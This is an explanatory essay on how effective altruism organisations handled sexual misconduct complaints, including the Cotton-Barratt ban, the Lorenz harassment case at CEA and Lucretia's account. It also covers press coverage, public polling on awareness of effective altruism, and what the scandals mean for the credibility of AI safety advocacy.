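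The boards barred him from EV's activities, including jobs, events and membership of its shared offices, for two years from his resignation. Before returning he had to complete training on sexual misconduct, and he would need the boards' permission to attend overnight events. Nearly half the two years had passed by the announcement, though CEA had already told him not to attend its events.

The boards found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, but said that the appearance of bias had damaged the credibility of her work. The Community Health team had no formal way to pass a case to someone without a conflict of interest and no clear policy on when to inform the boards. Few people checked Wise's decisions, and Ross, who led the team, had only partial information. The boards considered suspending or dismissing staff but decided that the mistakes, which they believed were unintentional,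 did not warrant it.

### The argument over the ban

Some forum users thought the ban was too harsh. One woman argued that turning a man down is always uncomfortable, so if discomfort were enough to justify a ban, almost everyone who had asked someone out would deserve one. A critic answered that the boards had relied on how often the banned man made advances, what he said and where he said it. The critic added that women do not normally report an ordinary advance to the Community Health team, so a series of reports suggested something worse.

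Cotton-Barratt then wrote that he knew of only one unprompted complaint. The team had heard of another case from a third party, had found one by making enquiries, and had learned of a couple more from him. This weakens the argument from the number of complaints, and it is another sign of underreporting, since most of the women in the cases he listed had never complained.

Others defended his character. One man who had removed abusive people from communities wrote that Cotton-Barratt did not resemble them, and that his behaviour came from misreading other people's feelings. He supported a temporary ban but thought two years was long. A critic objected that a skilled manipulator would also make a good impression on his male colleagues, so their praise could not show whether he had misread people or manipulated them. Somebody replied that an acquaintance's judgement is still some evidence. That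 is true, but it is weak evidence about how he treated younger women in private.

Accounts from people who knew him also conflicted. A woman who had met him in her late teens said his advice had helped her avoid being drawn into a manipulative situation involving other people. Someone who had worked closely with him for several years said he had favourites and treated others very poorly. One commenter, who had supported victims in other cases, noted that people in the thread could vouch for a man they knew by name but not for anonymous women. She feared the praise would discourage others from coming forward.

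### The Charity Commission's narrower question

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published that May, appears at first to contradict the boards. The Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had opened its inquiry into EV UK in December 2022 because FTX had collapsed. The inquiry mainly examined the charity's money and its trustees' conflicts of interest. On 12 February 2023, the day after Cotton-Barratt resigned, the trustees reported a "historic safeguarding incident" that involved a former trustee and predated his appointment.

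According to the Commission, an investigation by the trustees had found that the incident was isolated and that there were no wider problems of a similar kind within the charity. The Commission was reporting EV's own finding, not making an independent one. The boards, however, had described several women and repeated advances, some of which came after Wise's feedback and so apparently while he was a trustee.

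The difference in scope explains much of this. The law firm examined one man's conduct towards women in a loose community and how one team had handled it. The Charity Commission examined whether the trustees of a single British charity had met their legal duties, and advances to women outside that charity could fall outside its inquiry. The Commission praised the trustees for investigating promptly but said EV needed clearer complaints processes. It also found that their revised safeguarding policies generally followed its guidance but could be more robust, and it gave the trustees formal advice in January 2024.

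### The reforms

The Community Health team also reviewed its own practice. Chana Messinger, who oversaw the review, wrote that the team had consulted seven outside professionals in fields such as law and human resources, along with two effective altruists. Each of the main changes at EV and in the team addressed a particular fault.

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| Wise handled a complaint about a friend | Staff can pass such cases to a colleague, which is easier now that the team has more caseworkers |
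| Nobody had to tell the boards about a complaint against a trustee | The boards ordered written policies on conflicts of interest and escalation, and the team began developing a way to get independent opinions on complaints about people with power over it |
| Few people checked Wise's decisions | Caseworkers seek second opinions on difficult cases, and meet monthly to check that they are following the agreed practices |
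| EV appointed trustees without thorough checks | The boards consult the Community Health team about new trustees and make fuller background and reference checks |
| EV lacked clear safeguarding processes | The trustees revised their policies, and the Charity Commission advised them to go further |

Vetting would probably not have kept Cotton-Barratt off the board, because he joined in 2020, before the woman complained in 2021. The escalation policy matters more here, since under it the other trustees would have learned of the complaint two years earlier.

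One reader compared the reforms to a gambler's regret at not having bet on 23 after the ball has landed there, and asked what would have helped the team notice the problem before such a damaging failure. Wise answered that routine checks by other caseworkers had already proved useful in various situations. In one recent case, two caseworkers had written up their proposals separately before comparing them. Wise's answer is reasonable because a second person can catch errors that nobody has thought to write a rule about.

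The ban ended on 11 February 2025. By then EV was splitting up. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* had set out a plan for CEA and its other projects to become independent organisations, each of which could make its own decision about Cotton-Barratt. Neither EV nor CEA appears to have said publicly whether he completed the training or returned to events. *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* (2024), a thread of his short forum posts, includes one from April 2025 in which he reflected on his blind spots, hoping to help others avoid similar harm.

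### A complaint inside CEA

In October 2024 Zachary Robinson, who had run EV's American charity before becoming chief executive of CEA, published *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. It aimed in part to encourage effective altruists to take governance and operations more seriously. The next month he and others received a document that one CEA employee had written about another.

The other employee was Frances Lorenz, who helped organise CEA's conferences. She made the case public in February 2026 in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, which she signed "Fran" and in which she called the colleague "Riley". In the summer of 2024 she had been the victim of a rape unconnected with her work. By her account, Riley described the rape in the document, speculated about her mental health and recalled asking her out twice. He sent it to the personnel department, Robinson, his own manager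 and two other colleagues. At least 11 people eventually had access to it, in an organisation of about 50.

CEA did not tell Lorenz about the document. One of the recipients told her informally and read parts of it aloud to her. Lorenz turned to the Community Health team, which had the two employees' teams moved to separate rooms. According to Lorenz and her partner, CEA then told the Community Health team to stay out of a personnel matter. Senior staff took no further action that she knew of until she made a formal complaint, about nine months after Riley sent the document.

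Outside lawyers concluded that it amounted to harassment. CEA issued a no-contact order but kept inviting both employees to the same events, and staff suggested that the two use separate walking routes and mealtimes in their shared office. Lorenz resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside reviewer found that Riley's conduct was sexual harassment under the Equality Act 2010, and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Lorenz regards that failure as a breach of the Worker Protection Act 2023, which requires British employers to take such steps.

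After the appeal, CEA began a process that led to Riley's resignation, and Robinson sent Lorenz an apology that she found genuine. CEA also paid for a lawyer to advise Lorenz on a settlement, which left her free to speak. She had told a board member she intended to write publicly, and she could not tell whether the reviewer's findings or the prospect of publicity had changed CEA's approach.

### Robinson's explanation and the doubts

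CEA's chief executive apologised again on the forum and included himself among those who had failed her. Robinson explained that Riley had submitted the document as a complaint about a colleague's behaviour. CEA had to treat the complaint confidentially and avoid retaliating against him for making it. Robinson wrote that several staff members had concentrated on the complaint and so failed to recognise that the document itself was harmful.

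Lorenz replied that a document open to at least 11 people was hardly a confidential complaint. Another commenter thought Riley had done most of the improper sharing himself, because it was normal for the personnel department to consult CEA's lawyers and its chief operating officer. Even so, CEA could have met its duty to protect a complainant and protected Lorenz too, by removing the passages about her and dealing with them separately while it investigated Riley's complaint.

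According to Lorenz, the second reviewer saw no evidence that managers had believed they were looking at sexual harassment and ignored it, only that they had failed to identify it. Lorenz agreed, and blamed negligence and ignorance. The evidence the reviewer saw therefore rules out a deliberate cover-up, but several senior people still failed to recognise a serious problem in a document they had received.

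One sceptic found it hard to believe that so many people had independently failed such a basic test, and suspected that the document was milder than Lorenz described, perhaps a clumsy but legitimate complaint with too much personal detail. The sceptic also noted that Lorenz had only heard extracts from the document and seen CEA's summary.

Others replied that both outside reviews had found harassment, and that Robinson, who had received the document, had not disputed her description. A commenter explained that under the Equality Act, unwanted conduct can be harassment if it has the *effect* of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment, whatever the intent. The victim's perception counts, but so do the circumstances and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect, so the finding did not rest only on how Lorenz felt. Another commenter suggested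 that people overlooked the passages because this spared everyone a painful conversation with Lorenz and a dispute with Riley. CEA has not published either review, so the exact wording of the document is unknown, but there is good evidence for the main facts.

The case tested a different part of CEA from the one EV had reformed. The Community Health team has little power over people CEA does not employ, but CEA can discipline or dismiss its own staff, and must by law protect them. Its policy already required managers to act on suspected harassment. An escalation rule like the one EV ordered in 2024 would have made no difference, because the chief executive already had the document.

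Robinson said that CEA had begun training staff, hired a new personnel manager and planned further appointments. He doubted that training alone would be enough. CEA also introduced a policy on professional and personal interactions. Lorenz thought this missed the point because Riley had sent the document directly to several of the people responsible for receiving complaints. Some commenters called for CEA's leaders to resign, but Robinson was still writing as chief executive in a later forum comment.

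In October 2026, Lorenz and two colleagues announced in *Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz 2026) that they were collecting confidential reports of harassment and discrimination. They planned to use the reports to persuade funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), to require minimum standards from the organisations they support. One of the colleagues, Sarah Gokhale, who works at Coefficient Giving, said she had left CEA because of how it handled Lorenz's case. She had explained this in a critical exit interview, but wrote that nobody passed it on to CEA's leaders.

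## Effects on the public image of AI safety

Lorenz and her colleagues presented discrimination as a problem for the AI safety field, whereas TIME had presented sexual misconduct mainly as a problem for effective altruism. Later in 2023 one of TIME's sources, an AI researcher who writes as Lucretia, published a long essay on the EA Forum about why she had spoken to the magazine. She thought her experience was better described as that of a "woman in AI" than a "woman in EA", which is a broader description than either TIME's or Lorenz's. Her essay gives the background to an account TIME had already gathered, so it is not an additional case.

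### Who enters the field and who stays

Lucretia read the EA Forum and LessWrong as a teenager. As an undergraduate she met a man who worked on AI safety and, she says, led a group of men who studied "red pill" and pickup-artist manuals, which teach men to treat a woman's refusal as an obstacle. By her account he abused her, and used EA conferences and parties to find male followers and women to practise on. She came to associate his efforts to control women with the field's aim of controlling advanced AI. She began to hate AI safety, and left the field and EA for a long time.

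Lucretia later reported the man to the members of a large shared house that he was helping to run. She says he told influential AI researchers that she was vindictive and mentally unwell. She also says that he paid a self-described "EA coach" to investigate, and that the coach declared him innocent. The house's female co-leader spoke up for Lucretia and, by Lucretia's account, lost tens of thousands of dollars and had to stop raising money for her company. Lucretia did not name the man because she feared more retaliation, so readers have only her side. She has since returned to alignment research and intends to stay, but says that if she had cared a little less about AI, she might have moved to another field, such as cryptocurrency.

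AI safety lost Lucretia for several years before any magazine covered the subject. Misconduct harms recruitment separately from any harm done by articles about it, and the articles may even have helped some women. Lucretia found it cathartic to talk to the reporter, and considered that safer than confiding in the forum. She had hoped to improve how people treat women generally, and believed that EA could take the criticism. By the time she wrote her essay, she thought the forum had become much better at responding to such reports.

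The replies to her essay show how publicity might still keep women away. One commenter said that EA was the only community where they had ever had to warn newcomers about sexism, racism and abuse. A woman answered that she worried less about men in EA than about men in general, and that such warnings could worsen the gender imbalance by putting women off. She added that, according to the 2020 survey, fewer than 7% of effective altruists lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first commenter hoped she was right, but felt that the only choices were to warn women or to stop encouraging them to join. Either choice, though meant to protect women, could reduce the number who join.

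Lucretia accepted that "the Bay Area" was a better first description of the problem than "EA". She thought EA had taken much of the blame because it was the most recognisable group overlapping with a looser scene of parties and shared houses, and because FTX had put it in the news. She suggested that AI companies might deserve more of the responsibility, since their employees looked for recruits and business partners in those houses. Another commenter agreed that a company should investigate an employee who assaulted someone he was informally recruiting for it, but not if the two had only been at the same party. Lucretia replied that Silicon Valley is one "big, borderless workplace", a phrase she took from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A researcher at one company may invest in another, so a woman may need his goodwill wherever she applies. If she is right, the misconduct should count against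 the AI industry at least as much as against the AI safety community.

TIME reported that Sonia Joseph had moved away from effective altruism partly because of how it treated women, but she continued to work in AI. Lucretia wrote that she and other women had met men with red-pill beliefs in the early days of AI safety, and that some of these women left the field as a result. A commenter in the Bloomberg thread predicted that such articles could deter many people from joining the movement, at a time when its work on the long-term future needed people and influence more than money.

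These statements explain individual decisions, but they cannot show whether the share of women in AI safety changed. Measuring that would require counts from before and after February 2023. The 2020 survey cannot measure the change because it covered the whole EA movement and came before both articles.

### What the press and politicians used

A Future Perfect article discussed TIME's allegations in February 2023. Three prominent features on AI-risk advocates later that year relied on other criticisms rather than on the TIME or Bloomberg reporting.

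The earliest was a Washington Post feature from July, which the Anchorage Daily News also ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). It named two scandals that had damaged EA in the previous year: the fall of Bankman-Fried and a decades-old racist message by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn many people to AI safety. Stanford's student AI safety group stopped giving away copies of the book after the message surfaced. The group's founder had already written about the field's "reputational hazards" in the summer of 2022, and that September he advertised a seminar on AI safety without mentioning EA. At least one organiser was thus keeping his distance from the EA label before FTX fell and before either article appeared.

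In October, POLITICO's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices. Critics objected to the conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They also feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

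POLITICO's December feature, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, comes closest to TIME's subject. It described young effective altruists sharing a house in Washington, mentioned polyamory, and quoted people who called the movement a cult, but it did not mention sexual misconduct. Some of TIME's sources had also compared EA to a cult, but critics had other reasons to use the word, so the overlap is poor evidence that they took it from TIME. Senator Cory Booker complained that the field did not reflect the diversity of America, and Representative Valerie Foushee called extinction risks a distraction from concrete harms. Roel Dobbe, a Dutch safety researcher, had stopped using the term "AI safety" for his own work because he thought effective altruists had taken over the discussion. He said "it's a tainted word now".

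The critics may have ignored the allegations because their other objections bore more directly on policy, or because anonymous accusations are hard to use against a think tank. Three features from a single year can't rule out that others used the reporting or reveal what congressional staff said in private, but they show that AI-risk advocates still had access to power. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI that October. By then, senators from both parties were saying in public that AI frightened them.

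### What the public had heard

The articles could not have lowered most Americans' opinion of effective altruism, since most did not know what it was. Many people tell pollsters that they recognise a term when they only recognise the words in it, so Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to explain what effective altruism meant. Its 2023 paper, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, compared the results with a much higher figure from the pollster YouGov.

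| Survey of US adults | Said they knew of EA | Appeared to know what it was |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, before FTX fell (6,130 people) | 19% | 2.6% on the strictest check |
| YouGov, 2023 (1,000 people) | 22% | No check |
| Rethink Priorities, October 2023 | About 16% | 3%, or about 1% on a stricter check |
| Rethink Priorities, February to April 2025 (about 5,600 people) | 12% | 1–2%, or about 1% on a stricter check |

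Neither FTX nor the articles produced a large, lasting rise in awareness, although surveys this size could easily miss a small one. Awareness barely changed between Rethink Priorities' survey of 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024 and its 2025 survey. In the 2025 survey, 8% of people claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities had invented.

National averages may hide an effect on the people the field most wants to reach. Before FTX collapsed, Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism* found that awareness of the movement was higher among people with degrees and apparently higher still among students at the top 15 universities, though that sample was small. AI safety groups recruit heavily on such campuses, so the scandal could have reached many potential recruits even if most of the country never noticed it.

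Between 65% and 70% of people who knew what EA was in 2025 viewed it favourably, and between 20% and 28% viewed it unfavourably. Those who had also heard of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who had not. This suggests that FTX did some damage to EA's reputation, but people who have heard of FTX may differ from others in ways that also affect their view of EA.

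Rethink Priorities reported no similar comparison for the misconduct allegations, and one would have been difficult with its sample. If 1% to 2% of the 5,600 people knew what EA was, roughly 55 to 110 did, of whom perhaps 10 to 30 disliked it. Even if several of them had named the TIME article as their reason, an estimate of the article's effect would have been very uncertain.

The survey also gave a short description of EA to people who had not heard of it, and 57% responded favourably and 7% unfavourably. Women were more favourable than the population as a whole, although men were two to three times as likely to know of the movement. Dislike of EA's basic ideas therefore probably does little to explain why it has few women. But the description did not mention any scandal, so the answers do not show how women would react to one.

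### Why the effect is hard to isolate

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. TIME published its report on 3 February 2023, and Bloomberg followed on 7 March. Later in March, an open letter signed by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and others called for a pause in AI development. In May, another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google to warn about AI, and prominent researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

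The articles came out after the FTX fraud had made effective altruists look less trustworthy and while ChatGPT was making their main warning look more plausible. Any comparison of the AI safety field's standing in late 2022 and late 2023 includes the effects of all these events. FTX also prompted much of the press scrutiny that effective altruism then received, so some of the articles' effect may be an indirect effect of FTX. The field could have lost credibility because of the allegations and still have gained influence overall because ChatGPT impressed so many people.

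Rethink Priorities' *US Public Opinion on AI Policy and Risk* surveyed 2,444 adults about regulation, the risk of extinction and pausing AI research. A single poll can't show how opinion changed, and even a series of polls couldn't separate the articles' effect from ChatGPT's. Researchers could test the effect of the allegations more directly by showing a summary of them to a random half of respondents, then asking all respondents how far they trusted AI safety researchers. Nobody appears to have tried this, so the articles' effect on public trust is unmeasured.

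### From conduct to credibility

The misconduct described in the articles gives readers almost no reason to change their minds about whether advanced AI threatens humanity. Evidence should change someone's mind about a claim only if it is more likely, or less likely, when the claim is true than when it is false. Men in the Bay Area would presumably have harassed women about as often whether or not AI was a threat.

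Most people can't check the technical arguments, however, and have to rely partly on what researchers tell them. How informative a group's warning is depends on how much more likely the group is to give it when AI is dangerous than when it is safe. Suppose a group would warn of disaster 90% of the time if AI were dangerous and 30% of the time if it were safe. Its warning should triple a listener's odds that AI is dangerous (90/30 = 3). If social pressure raised the 30% to 60%, the same warning should multiply the odds by only 1.5. Evidence of such pressure makes the warning less informative, but it doesn't turn the warning into a reason to think AI is safe.

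There is some evidence that people in the field feel pressure to stay quiet. Many of the women who spoke to TIME asked for anonymity because a few people controlled the jobs in their field. Researchers who doubted the case for catastrophic risk asked POLITICO for anonymity because they feared losing money from EA-linked funders. If people are afraid to report harassment or question the research, outsiders should be slower to treat apparent agreement within the field as independent confirmation. This pressure is a stronger reason for caution than the misconduct itself, and it would be a reason for caution even if there had been no misconduct.

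Lucretia's essay raises a more direct doubt about alignment researchers' judgement. She says a few of them wrote a document about her case in which they speculated that she was mentally ill and dismissed her reports as "correlated weak events". She thinks they ignored the mediators' biases and did not properly consider base rates. If her description is accurate, people who took pride in careful reasoning reasoned badly about a man they knew. But the document is not public, and a few people's mistakes about a friend are weak evidence about their technical work.

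The communities' record of policing themselves is more relevant to AI governance, because the field's proposals often depend on organisations noticing danger and restraining their own staff. The failures at Effective Ventures, and at CEA as late as 2025, give outsiders a reason to want independent checks on any safety organisation. But AI companies and the field's critics would not necessarily police themselves better. A writer for Future Perfect had seen other San Francisco subcultures discover patterns of abuse among their own members, so the weakness is not unique to people who worry about AI.

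By mid-2023 people could also take the risk seriously without trusting the Bay Area groups. Bengio and Hinton had built their reputations in AI research rather than effective altruism. Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, disliked how much AI safety writing bypassed expert review and still thought climate change was the bigger threat. But the Anchorage Daily News version of the feature reported that ChatGPT and later models had persuaded him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

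Lucretia went further than most critics and called sexual predators in the industry a "sociological AI safety problem". She feared that men who made light of women's suffering might build the same attitude into AI systems, but gave no evidence that it had affected any system. She also proposed a fund to pay for lawsuits against powerful offenders. Her concern about offenders having power is easier to support, since a man who deceives his colleagues and punishes people who report him would be a bad choice to control an important technology, whatever values its designers give it.
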